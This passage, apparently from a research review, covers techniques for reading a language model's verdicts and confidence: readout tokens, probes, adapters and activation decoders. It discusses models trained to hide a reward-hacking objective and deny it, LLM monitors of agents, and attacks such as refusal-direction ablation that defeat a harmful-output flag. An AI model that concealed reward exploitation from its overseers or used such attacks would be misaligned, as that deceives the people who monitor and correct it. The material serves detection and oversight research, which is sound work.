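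It is less clear what this probe detects. Its labels mark whether the solution was correct, but the grader is usually right, so the training data cannot distinguish a probe that tracks correctness from one that tracks the grader's opinion. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explicitly trains its probe on whether the grader's verdict was right, so its score indicates how far to trust that verdict.

The probe's gains also depended on testing it on the same collection it was trained on. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the grader's own p(YES) did better in five of six cases. The two collections also differed in numerical precision and in the permitted length of replies, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop. p(YES) was the safer choice without labelled examples from the setting where the monitor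 would run.

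## Designing the readout token: form, position and loss

At the last layer, a model's own p(YES) and a linear probe have the same mathematical form. This makes it possible to work out what a new token adds and what each further step of training adds.

### Two new tokens make a linear probe

Suppose developers add two tokens to a model's vocabulary, A for "the answer is right" and B for "the answer is wrong". They freeze everything else and train only the two output vectors, u_A and u_B. Where the verdict belongs, the model turns its final hidden state h into probabilities:

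P(A) = exp(u_A · h) / Z and P(B) = exp(u_B · h) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(u · h) over the whole vocabulary. It is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when developers compare them:

P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B) · h)] = σ((u_A − u_B) · h)

The difference between the logits of tokens A and B is a linear probe on the last hidden state, with weights θ = u_A − u_B. It lacks the constant b, but a fitted threshold can replace it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in fine-tuning, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token. When computed over A and B alone, it is the same loss that is used to fit a probe. With the same examples and penalty on large weights, the two tokens and the probe should give the same scores.

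The new pair does have an advantage over YES and NO, whose margin measures the hidden state along one fixed direction. A probe learns its direction from labelled examples, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, and new tokens can too. But the new tokens still use only one layer at one position. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that average a linear score over every position in a text, which a token on a frozen model can't do. This matters because evidence that a probe can detect at earlier positions may be missing at the last one, as Doda (2026) found in *Before the Last Token*.

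### What an inserted token and an adapter add

Developers can get around this by inserting a trigger token after the text and training its *input embedding*, the vector that represents the token when it enters the first layer. In each layer, attention compares a "query" computed from the trigger's current vector with "keys" computed from the earlier positions, and copies the most information from the positions that match best. Changing the embedding changes the queries, so training can make the trigger attend to, say, the line where a calculation went wrong. The final hidden state at the trigger's position then contains the information copied there.

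Earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so the answer and its activations don't change. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) trains new words this way and notes that the frozen model's output is guaranteed to be identical whenever the new word is absent. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) also trains only the new embeddings, and initializes them with the embeddings of unrelated existing words. Both papers use the new words to control what a model writes, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not its use for reporting verdicts.

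The disadvantage is that the trigger may set off new computation. *All or None* (2024) derives a case in which it does not. If adding a question only multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, the answer probabilities are still the output of a linear probe on the state before the question. Real models may not meet this condition, and then a good verdict doesn't show that the model had reached it before the trigger.

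An adapter changes the computation itself. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3.4 million trainable parameters, compared with 4,096 for one embedding. It can preserve information that would otherwise have faded by the last layer, and it can also teach the model to make a judgement it could not make before.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used an adapter to train a Llama model to follow each answer with its percentage chance of being right, and compared it with a linear classifier on the untrained model's last hidden state. Averaged over five sets of questions, the adapter's AUROC was 0.674 and the classifier's 0.656. But this classifier started from the model's own output vectors, and a copy that started from random weights reached only 0.634. The two classifiers can represent exactly the same functions, so the starting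 point alone made a difference of 0.022, more than the adapter's lead of 0.018. That lead is therefore weak evidence that training inside the model helped. The classifiers also read only the last layer, and a probe on an earlier layer might have done better.

The adapter also altered the answers it was meant to judge. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA, the question set used for training, and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA. Split-personality training avoids this by switching its adapter on only for the review.

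| What developers train | What the verdict can draw on | What becomes harder to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of two new tokens | The last hidden state at one position | Nothing more than with any probe |
| Input embedding of a trigger token | Whatever attention can fetch from earlier positions | Whether the model already held the verdict or worked it out when asked |
| An adapter | Whatever the changed weights can compute | Whether the original model could have reached the verdict at all |

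Developers who train an adapter and output vectors together can test which of them improved the readout. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) runs this test on checkpoints saved during a model's original training. It decodes the hidden state from one checkpoint with the output vectors of another to see what the output vectors contribute. It also trains a separate probe on the same state to see what the state contains regardless of those vectors.

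### Confident and unconfident tokens

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) described an early design of this kind in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, released in October 2024. They wanted a small model to answer the questions it could and pass the rest to a larger one. They had the small model answer every training question, appended a "confident" token to its right answers and an "unconfident" token to its wrong ones, and fine-tuned it on the result with a LoRA adapter. The embeddings of both tokens started as the average of the existing embeddings. The score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability of the two tokens.

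Ordinary fine-tuning on this data would have a bad side effect. Suppose the model answered YES to "Is 91 a prime number?" The training text is then the question, the word YES and the unconfident token, and the usual loss is

−log P(YES | question) − log P(unconfident | question, YES)

The first term makes the wrong answer more likely. Chuang and colleagues therefore mask it, so the model learns only to label this answer with the unconfident token. For right answers they keep both terms. They also drop a tuned proportion of the unconfident examples. They tested the masking only on OpenbookQA, where it improved the combined system for both small models.

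Their main measure is the share of questions that the small model must pass on before the combined system matches a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama the shares were:

| Source of the confidence score | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Probability of the answer, after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
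| Probability of "Yes" when asked if confident | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning can also improve the small model's answers, so it may account for some of the advantage over simply asking. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and its gains range from 5 points on GSM8K to 51 on MMLU.

The confidence tokens also helped with a task they were not trained on. The researchers removed the right option from half of a set of multiple-choice questions, and the tokens separated these questions from the intact ones better than every baseline did.

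Transfer to new questions varied more between models. When Chuang and colleagues trained the tokens on OpenbookQA and tested them on MMLU, Mistral had to hand off 75% of questions, compared with 70% after training on MMLU itself. For Llama, the share rose from about 40% to 70%, though they call the loss slight.

### Why a scoring rule can reward honest probabilities

Deciding which questions to pass on requires only a good ranking of them by confidence. The confidence tokens' probabilities were less reliable than their ranking. The *Brier score* is the average of (y − p)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On MMLU, the Llama model's confidence tokens scored 0.320, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 0.5.

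The Brier score has a property that makes it useful as a training loss. Suppose an answer has a true chance η of being right and the model reports p. The expected squared error is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

Only the first part depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = η. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30. A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if reporting the true chance minimizes its expected value. Squared error and cross-entropy are both proper scoring rules. The absolute error |y − p| is not, since with the same true chance its expected value is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of 1.

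Li and colleagues apply the idea to a scale of confidence tokens. After its answer, the model writes "Confidence:" and a number i from 0 to N, where N is 100 for Llama and 9 for the other two models. They take the model's probabilities q_i for these numbers alone, rescaled to add up to 1, and minimise

Σ q_i (y − i/N)²

The loss is the squared error the model would make on average if it drew its number at random from the distribution q. The labels only mark answers as right or wrong, so nobody has to decide how confident the model should have been. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when q puts all its probability on the number nearest the true chance, which is 67 for a true chance of 0.667.

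In this design the *value* of the emitted token is the score, and training pushes the model to choose one value with certainty. With only two tokens, for 0 and 1, the same formula reduces to the absolute error, |y − q₁|. By the same proof, training would then push the probability q₁ towards 0 or 1 and reward overconfidence. Developers who want the probability of a single yes/no token to be the score should train with (y − q₁)² or cross-entropy instead.

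A proper scoring rule also rewards honesty only about the training data. If developers keep all the right answers but only a fraction α of the wrong ones, the report with the lowest loss becomes

η / [η + α(1 − η)]

With α = 0.5, an answer whose true chance is 0.7 should now get 0.82. All the log-odds shift by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and adding a constant to the log-odds can correct the probabilities. This shift may be one reason Chuang and colleagues' confidence tokens gave poor probabilities despite being trained with a proper loss. Overfitting may be another, since a scoring rule determines where the minimum lies but doesn't guarantee that training on limited examples will reach it.

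Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions in four minutes. They report the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. On new HotpotQA questions, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Across all five question sets, it fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and the AUROC of Llama's stated confidence rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Qwen's calibration error fell less, from 0.378 to 0.287.

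But a simpler baseline ranked answers almost as well. When the researchers asked the untrained Llama model whether its answer was true and read the probability, the AUROC was 0.669. On TriviaQA this baseline was well ahead, with 0.775 against 0.682. Its calibration was much worse, at 0.343, but a threshold or rescaling fitted to labelled examples might have fixed much of that. For Llama, then, the training mostly corrected the numbers the model reported and did little to improve how it ranked its answers.

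Li and colleagues also trained Llama to score its confidence in GPT-4o's answers with a confidence token. These scores reached an average AUROC of 0.628, against 0.595 for GPT-4o's self-reported confidence. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so its scores must have come from the text and its own knowledge.

### A token that can appear at any point

A confidence token comes at a fixed place, but the red flag token of Xhonneux and colleagues has to become likely wherever harmful text begins, which can be anywhere in a reply. The rest of the output has to stay the same. To train the token, they insert it at a random position i in a harmful reply and minimise a weighted sum of three terms.

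- The first is the cross-entropy of the red flag token at every position from a minimum offset up to i.
- The second compares the model's predictions after the token with the original model's predictions for the same reply without it.
- The third compares the two models' predictions on harmless conversations.

The comparisons use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term trains the model to continue as if the flag were not there, and the third keeps its behaviour in ordinary conversations unchanged. No term makes the harmful reply more likely, so the design has the same safeguard as the masked loss for wrong answers.

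Applying the first term to all the earlier positions gave better results than applying it only to position i, but it also trains the model to produce the flag right after the user's request, before the model has written anything. The model then judges the request more than the reply, and the flag becomes likely even when the model refuses. For Llama and Mistral, the researchers therefore left out the first few positions. They also drew i from a distribution that favours early positions.

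Unlike a pair of tokens, a single flag has no partner against which to measure it. Its log-probability is

log P(flag) = u_flag · h − log Z

and Z now stays in the formula. The score therefore also depends on how strongly the other words compete, so it is not quite a linear probe. It can also be tiny and still informative, which is why thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01 worked. Adding a constant c to the flag's logit multiplies its odds by e^c, so adding 6.9 would turn 0.001 into about 0.5. As with the output margin, this moves the threshold and leaves the ranking alone.

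People who don't run the model themselves may be unable to see small probabilities. Gulati and Wunder mention a commercial interface that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and a flag token with a probability of 0.001 may not be among them. According to *VERDI* (2026), Anthropic's interface returned no token probabilities at all as of March 2026, and OpenAI's hid them when its models were reasoning.

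The flag models kept almost all of their performance on standard benchmarks. They resisted nearly every attack in which the attacker wrote the beginning of the reply or asked the same question up to 16 times. Xhonneux and colleagues count either a refusal or a flag as a success, so these results include refusals that the original models would have given anyway. The flag also worked after several harmless turns of conversation, although all the training examples had a single turn. Attacks on the activations were more effective. Removing the direction associated with refusal defeated the defence on Mistral and Phi, but not on Llama.

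### Before, during or after the answer

Whether the flag needs a variable position is less clear. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version that always puts the flag at the start of the reply, and it did just as well against most attacks. The two versions differed only when an attacker had fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful examples and the researchers then added the flag's adapter back. The variable-position version still recognised harmful replies, but the fixed one had a much worse trade-off between detections and false alarms.

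A readout token judges an answer's correctness better when it comes after the answer. When Li and colleagues had their trained Llama model state its confidence before answering, average AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643 and calibration error rose from 0.108 to 0.177. The largest drop in AUROC, from 0.701 to 0.624, was on GSM8K's mathematics problems. A token that comes before the answer can only predict how well the model will do on such a question, whereas a later one can also use the states that the model computed while answering. The early token is still useful when the aim is to avoid generating an answer that is likely to be wrong, and its AUROC was higher than the 0.595 that the untrained model achieved when it stated its confidence first.

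### Before or after written reasoning

Many graders write an analysis before giving a verdict, so the verdict token may only copy what the analysis has already settled. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied graders that check claims against evidence and can answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". Four recent models chose a side on 21% to 48% of the claims whose correct label was "conflicting". Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second when the models chose.

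The first attempt asked for the verdict as a single letter. The next most likely tokens after the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text, while the letters for the other verdicts had log-probabilities between −24 (about one in 26 billion) and −30. The second attempt used the normal format, in which a field for reasoning comes before the verdict. Over 279 responses from one model, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the model wrongly took a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

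Graders may still notice the conflict. Xu showed two other models the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked whether it pointed both ways. The models said it did in 66% and 62% of the cases where they had wrongly taken a side, but in only 8% and 12% of the cases where they had rightly taken one. The question itself may have prompted them to see the conflict, so they may not have noticed it when they gave their verdicts. Still, the result shows that a readout after the reasoning can miss a judgement that a separate question elicits.

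Token probabilities are often close to 1 when a model gives its answer. *VERDI* reports that between 99.4% and 100% of them exceeded 0.999 on two datasets when graders replied in a structured format. On two of its datasets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) deals with this by going back to a point 95% of the way through the model's reasoning, asking for a one-token answer there and recording the probabilities of the options. The model had already settled on an answer by then, so developers who want to see the judgement form would have to read it earlier.

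Another option is to skip the reasoning and read the first token of the reply, but an untrained grader may not begin with its verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) therefore reads the first token only when the grader begins with a verdict, and otherwise lets it write. Across ten set-ups, this avoided 85.5% of the writing. When the first token was used, it gave the wrong verdict in 0% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the set-up. Training a readout token should make the format more dependable, but developers should check that it does, since this is easy to verify.

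Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, compared one-token verdicts with verdicts given after reasoning. Their Qwen3 models read conversations or records of an AI agent's work and decided whether these met a written criterion, such as containing an attempt to cause harm with computers. In the one-token version, the model answers 1 or 0, and the score is P(1) / [P(0) + P(1)]. In the other, the model reasons and then gives a number from 0 to 100, because the probability of 1 no longer reflects its confidence after reasoning.

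Before any training, verdicts given after reasoning were clearly better than one-token verdicts, and combining several rounds of reasoning improved them further. Martin and Roger then trained an adapter with a loss only on the single classification token. This improved the one-token verdicts and also the reasoned ones, which had played no part in the training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training on one-token verdicts about cyber harm raised the AUROC with reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94. One-token training did about as well as a simple form of reinforcement learning applied to the reasoning, and using both in turn worked best.

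The two kinds of verdict can also improve each other. The researchers let a model label a dataset by reasoning, trained it on those labels with the one-token loss, and repeated the cycle five times. Without any true labels, the model approached the performance of one trained on them.

These results make one-token training attractive, but the adapter also changed how the model judged the material, rather than only exposing a judgement the model already had. When the model reasoned in words after training, it more often noticed the hidden side task in an agent's record and more often treated that task as suspicious.

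Martin and Roger also found two ways in which the token can fail to answer the question asked. In the first, which they call *overflowing*, a model trained to detect cyber harm also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyber harm. In the second, *sticking*, a trained model kept answering yes for harmful conversations when asked about the same kind of conversation whether the user was French, a question it had answered correctly before training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both faults.

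A classification example contributes one token to the loss, while an average instruction example contributes about 4,000. When the two kinds of data were simply mixed, the instruction data almost overwhelmed the training signal from the verdicts. Giving the classification tokens more weight in the loss prevented this.

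## Training a switchable adapter to review the model's own answers

Split-personality training keeps its adapter off until the answer is complete, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that ConfTuner caused in Llama's answers. The adapter then switches on and writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a model that exploits supposed flaws in its reward and always denies doing so, and the best version judged 96% of answers correctly. The adapter works well as a detector on this test, but the evidence that it gets its verdicts from the model's internal state is much weaker.

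### From a recorded answer to a flag

A user might ask for feedback on a poor essay when the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) tells the model not to upset anyone. Developers turn this into a training example in four steps.

1. They let the original model answer and record what it writes, which here is mostly praise.
2. They remove the token that ends the model's turn and put a new trigger token in its place.
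3. They add an instruction that asks for a review of the answer, in this case for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.
4. They train a LoRA adapter to continue with a written review and a flag, which here should be FAIL.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the review and the flag:

−Σ log P(next target token | system prompt, request, answer, trigger, instruction, target so far)

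The answer appears only as context, so, as with the confidence tokens, training doesn't make bad answers more likely.

Some instructions are written in the model's own voice and state that its personality has changed and it can now be honest. In others, a user tells the model that it is under investigation. Each instruction names the kind of fault to look for, because otherwise an example whose target review discusses only sycophancy could teach the adapter to omit a reward hack in the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the target reviews after comparing the model's answers under two different system prompts.

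### Why the review cannot change the answer

The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, and the review comes only afterwards. Before the user's next message, the system deletes the trigger token and everything after it, so later answers can't draw on the review either.

Dietz and colleagues contrast this approach with OpenAI's "confessions" (2025), a method that trains the same weights that write the answers and could in theory make those answers worse. With a separate adapter, developers can train the reviewer to flag problems as readily as they like without making the model's own answers more cautious. This would no longer be guaranteed if they used the reviewer's verdicts to train the main model.

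The adapter may still change the hidden states that the review is based on. In the basic version, it is active over the whole conversation during the review, so the modified model reprocesses the request and the answer from the first token and computes new hidden states for them. These may resemble the states that produced the answer, but they are not the same.

A *masked* version switches the adapter on only from the trigger token onwards, so all earlier hidden states stay as the original model computed them. It also takes less compute. At each layer and position, a model stores the vectors that later positions use for attention, and the masked reviewer can reuse them, while the basic reviewer has to process the conversation again.

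### A model with an invented secret

To test a method that uncovers hidden judgements, researchers need a model whose secret they know. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained such a model to pursue a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first trains on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training teaches the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it does so.

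Dietz and colleagues used a public replication based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Among other habits, this model adds population figures in brackets when it mentions countries, and developers trained it to deny exploiting its reward. Because the preferences are fictional, an outside reader may well find the population figures odd but has no reason to recognise them as an exploit.

They trained adapters on two sets of examples. One used answers by the ordinary Llama. The other was *on-policy*, meaning that the model under review had written the answers. It left out all topics related to reward hacking and kept seven others, such as jailbreaks and oversimplification. Neither set contained any of the invented preferences. The test then used equal numbers of answers that showed one of the preferences ("bad") and answers that did not ("good"):

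| Reviewer | Masked | Training answers from | Bad answers caught | Good answers passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test model, no adapter | – | – | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | – | – | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Test model with adapter | No | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Test model with adapter | No | Test model | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Test model with adapter | Yes | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
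| Test model with adapter | Yes | Test model | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The first row shows that the model doesn't confess when given the instructions alone. A reader of the longer report by Dietz and colleagues suspected that the unusual prompt format might be bypassing the model's training to deny. The reader ran the same prompts without the adapter and got no confessions either. The confessions therefore depend on the adapter's training. That training also transfers well, since the on-policy adapter had seen no examples of reward hacking.

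The second row is evidence against the claim that outsiders can't see these exploits. The ordinary Llama had no knowledge of the invented paper, yet it flagged 46.1% of the bad answers and only 1.7% of the good ones, so many of the bad answers must be detectable from their text alone. This baseline's overall accuracy also depended on the instruction, ranging from 56% to 77%.

Each percentage rests on at least 1,000 answers, so the sampling error on a figure like 96% should be only about one point. That doesn't include variation between training runs, because Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration only once to limit the cost. They also report only the best result from two to four instructions. The choice of instruction changed accuracy by at most one point for the unmasked adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers, but by up to nine points for the on-policy adapters.

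### What masking costs

Masking, which preserves the states behind the answer exactly, lowered overall accuracy from 96.0% to 84.8% with one set of training examples and to 87.3% with the other. The 96.0% came from a reviewer without access to the original states. The drop suggests that the adapter does not mainly retrieve a judgement from those states, since preserving them would then have helped, or at least done little harm.

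The two masked adapters also err in opposite directions, one missing bad answers and the other flagging good ones, which suggests that their thresholds differ. The separation d′ allows a rough correction. On the same bell-curve assumption as before,

d′ = z(share of bad answers caught) + z(share of good answers passed)

where z is the inverse of Φ. This gives 3.5 for the unmasked adapters, 2.6 for the masked on-policy adapter, 2.1 for the other masked adapter and 2.0 for ordinary Llama without any adapter. With the best possible threshold, the accuracies would be about 96%, 90%, 86% and 84%. The assumption is crude and the estimates depend heavily on small error rates. Still, one of the masked adapters may separate good from bad answers hardly better than an untrained model that knows nothing of the secret.

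The masked on-policy adapter does better, as one would expect if it reads something from its own model's states. But the two sets of examples also covered different topics, and one run of each is too few to tell whether reading those states explains the difference.

In the discussion of their longer report, Dietz and colleagues and several readers considered why masking hurts. One explanation concerns attention, which matches a query q in the review with keys k at earlier positions. An adapter that is active everywhere changes both:

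(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk

Masking removes the last two terms. The judgement may be present in the original states but hard to look up, because the model had no need to make it easy. Changing the keys could make it easier to find. One reader proposed testing this explanation. If it is right, an adapter that leaves the keys unchanged should do about as badly as a masked one, and masking should ruin an adapter that changes little except the keys.

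The other explanation is that an unmasked adapter has more computation available, because it can check for misconduct at every token of the answer, whereas a masked adapter has to start at the trigger. In that case the adapter is analysing the text afresh, and the original states need not have contained a verdict. Dietz and colleagues also suggest a hybrid that reserves a few neurons for the reviewer and runs them alongside the unmodified states, but they have not built it.

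### A reviewer that does not share the secret

*Ablating Split Personality Training*, a later paper by a member of the team, tests the method with parts removed one at a time. In the most telling experiment, the adapter was trained on the ordinary Llama, which had never learned the invented preferences and so had no hidden preferences to report. This adapter performed as well as the one trained on the test model. Across all configurations, the adapters caught about 95–98% of the bad answers, while accuracy on good answers varied more. The author concludes that the adapter is more likely to be classifying reward hacking from the output than reporting knowledge that only the model has about itself.

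Ordinary Llama scored 46.1% as an outsider without training. Once it had trained on the same examples as the insider, it did about as well as the insider, so the 46.1% was not the limit of what an outsider can find in the text.

The trigger token isn't needed either. An adapter trained on a plain follow-up question from the user reached 95.2% on 352 held-out training-style examples after one and a half passes through the data, while the split-personality version needed four passes to reach 92.9%. Training on the flag alone, without the written review, gave 93.2% on these examples and changed the average on the test model's answers by no more than 0.1 points. With these parts removed, the method is close to an ordinary readout token, since it trains an adapter to answer a question with a one-word verdict.

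The test model's own adapter had access to hidden knowledge that the adapter on ordinary Llama lacked, but it didn't need that knowledge to get the flags right. It used the word "reward" in 10.8% of its reviews and sometimes named the Oxford study. The adapter on ordinary Llama used the word in 0.5% of its reviews and never wrote "reward model". It described the same population figures as padding or specification gaming, a general term for following a task's literal wording but missing its purpose.

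Dietz and colleagues made the same point in a further experiment, where they switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked about the model's behaviour in other languages. The model replied that it asks German speakers for tips, overdoes compliments in Chinese and avoids formal Japanese. The conversation contained no text that could have supplied this list. These are selected examples without a success rate, but they are good evidence that the adapter can undo trained denial. However, they reveal general knowledge stored in the model's weights, whereas the flags are supposed to report a latent judgement about one particular answer. A separate test by Dietz and colleagues, which swaps system prompts, suggests that the adapter relies on both its own reasoning and surface clues.

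### How strong was the probe?

Dietz and colleagues also compared their method with linear probes on Qwen3-14B, using 720 examples from nine topics:

| | Probe | Split-personality adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Topics used in training | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Held-out topics | 81.0% | 90.6% |

They fitted the probes by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error between prediction and label plus a penalty on large weights. They tried layers 10, 20 and 30 of the model's 40, separately and together, and either the last token of the answer or the average over all its tokens. The average at layer 20 worked best. They chose these settings by accuracy on the same validation set that the 88.2% comes from, which if anything overstates the probe's accuracy.

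The probe nevertheless had a large handicap, because it read only the states of the answer, which come before the instruction specifying what to look for. The adapter read everything, including that instruction. An answer that flatters the user but contains no invented statistics should fail a review for flattery and pass one for invented statistics, but the probe's input doesn't show which review is being done. The handicap should matter most on new topics, where the gap grew from 5.7 to 9.6 points.

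A prompted probe like Tillman and Mossing's would be a fairer baseline. If it read the activations at the end of the instruction, it would have the same text and question as the adapter, and any remaining gap would show what the adapter's changes to the computation contribute. A probe that can weight some of the answer's tokens more than others would also be stronger than one that uses a plain average. The current comparison shows that the adapter beats a simple probe, but not how much of its lead comes from being told what to judge.

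### Where the reviews go wrong

The adapters transfer well to most topics they have not trained on, but they detect invented statistics very poorly unless the training examples include them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic or reward-hacking model knowingly acts against the user's interests, while a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, which would leave the reviewer with nothing to report. The result can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the reviewer works from the text, where flattery is easy to see but an invented percentage looks just like a real one.

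Reviews and flags sometimes contradict each other. Many reviews correctly describe the exploit, argue that it was legitimate this time and end in PASS. When the researchers asked about habits in writing code, the model denied having any, but its denial listed several habits that its training had given it, such as unnecessary wrapping elements in web pages, and its flag was PASS. On good answers, the adapter sometimes found a real exploit that was not on the invented list, and the scoring counted this as an error.

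The flag's share of the loss is probably not the main problem. If the loss weights all tokens equally, a flag at the end of a hundred-token review contributes only about one hundredth of it, but training on the flag alone didn't consistently improve the flags. A better threshold on the flag's probability might help, since the published results use only the flag itself, not its probability.

Some of the adapter's reviews describe the model's conduct from outside, with phrases such as "this appears to be", or mention a lack of evidence that an exploit was intentional. Dietz and colleagues worry that this wording encourages the adapter to rely on what an outsider could know. They propose writing all training reviews in the first person, which would change the style but would not by itself make the adapter use any new information. Prompts can also manipulate the adapter, as they can the model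 it reviews.

### Putting the activations into the loss

Nothing in the split-personality loss refers to activations. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, add a term that does refer to them. They start from a fine-tuned model that may have a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French when a rare string appears. They average its hidden states over its fine-tuning prompts, subtract the average over neutral prompts, and call the difference the behaviour direction v. An adapter then learns to continue general statements about the model's own conduct while the loss includes

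max(0, η − cos(h, v))

at several layers. This term is positive until the hidden state h points sufficiently towards v, so it pushes the adapter to keep the behaviour active while the model describes itself. Another term stops the model from acting the behaviour out and simply replying in French.

In Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests, their method revealed all seven hidden behaviours. The closest alternative, introspection adapters, is trained on a collection of models with known behaviours. Its results ranged from near-perfect to no correct reports, and where it failed, it confidently described the wrong behaviour. Replacing v with a random direction in Kutsyk and Zieliński's method produced no useful reports, so the content of the direction matters. But their method needs the fine-tuning data, and it produces descriptions of a model's general habits instead of judgements of particular answers.

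### Decoders that receive activations directly

Another family of methods keeps the model under study fixed and trains a second model, the *decoder*, to read its activations. The decoder usually starts as a copy of the first model. It doesn't receive the original text. Researchers insert the first model's hidden states into the decoder's input or early layers, where they replace words or are added to placeholder tokens.

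*LatentQA*, a 2024 paper by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, introduced the approach that later work followed. Its training examples come from conversations in which a system prompt tells the model how to behave, for instance like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the model will behave, and it learns to give the answer written by a model that has seen the system prompt.

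*Activation oracles* broaden this training. According to Anthropic, they learn from the LatentQA questions, from seven classification datasets rewritten as yes/no questions, and from predicting the words before or after the position that supplied the activation, which needs no labels. An oracle receives one or more hidden states and any question in plain language. The researchers gave it activations from a model trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and asked for the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, although they had trained only on activations from the original models.

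*Natural language autoencoders* need neither questions nor labelled answers. A verbaliser V turns one hidden state into a short text, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the state from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

To keep the text readable, they first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The trained versions recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

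| Method | Learns from | Receives in use | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled cases | One hidden state or an average | A score |
| Split-personality adapter | Reviews of recorded answers | The whole text, an instruction and hidden states at every layer | A review and a flag |
| LatentQA decoder | Questions about system prompts | Hidden states and a question | An answer |
| Activation oracle | The same, plus classification and nearby text | Hidden states and a question | An answer |
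| Natural language autoencoder | Recovering a state from its description | One hidden state, no question | A description |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a verbaliser to a follow-up question, and both also apply to readout tokens. First, a question after the answer lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole text, when the aim is to learn what it represented while answering. A verbaliser receives a single state, so it has less material for new conclusions. Second, a follow-up question relies on the model's honesty.

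They also tested autoencoders on the Haiku 3.5 model with the invented Oxford paper. An AI agent that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably managed. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through named individual habits but not the reason for them. Some doubt remains because the verbaliser started as a copy of the test model, so its own weights contained the information it was supposed to read from the activations.

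Descriptions also contain many false details. For example, a verbaliser describing a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. Themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training goal, because a description can identify the right activation for the reconstructor and still be wrong about what that activation does in the model.

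### Reading the state or rebuilding the text

The main objection to all these decoders is *text inversion*. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the words that produced them, so a decoder can recover those words and answer as any reader of the text would. Its answer then reveals nothing about the model's own judgement. Activation oracles are especially open to this objection, since about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples are tasks in finding nearby words.

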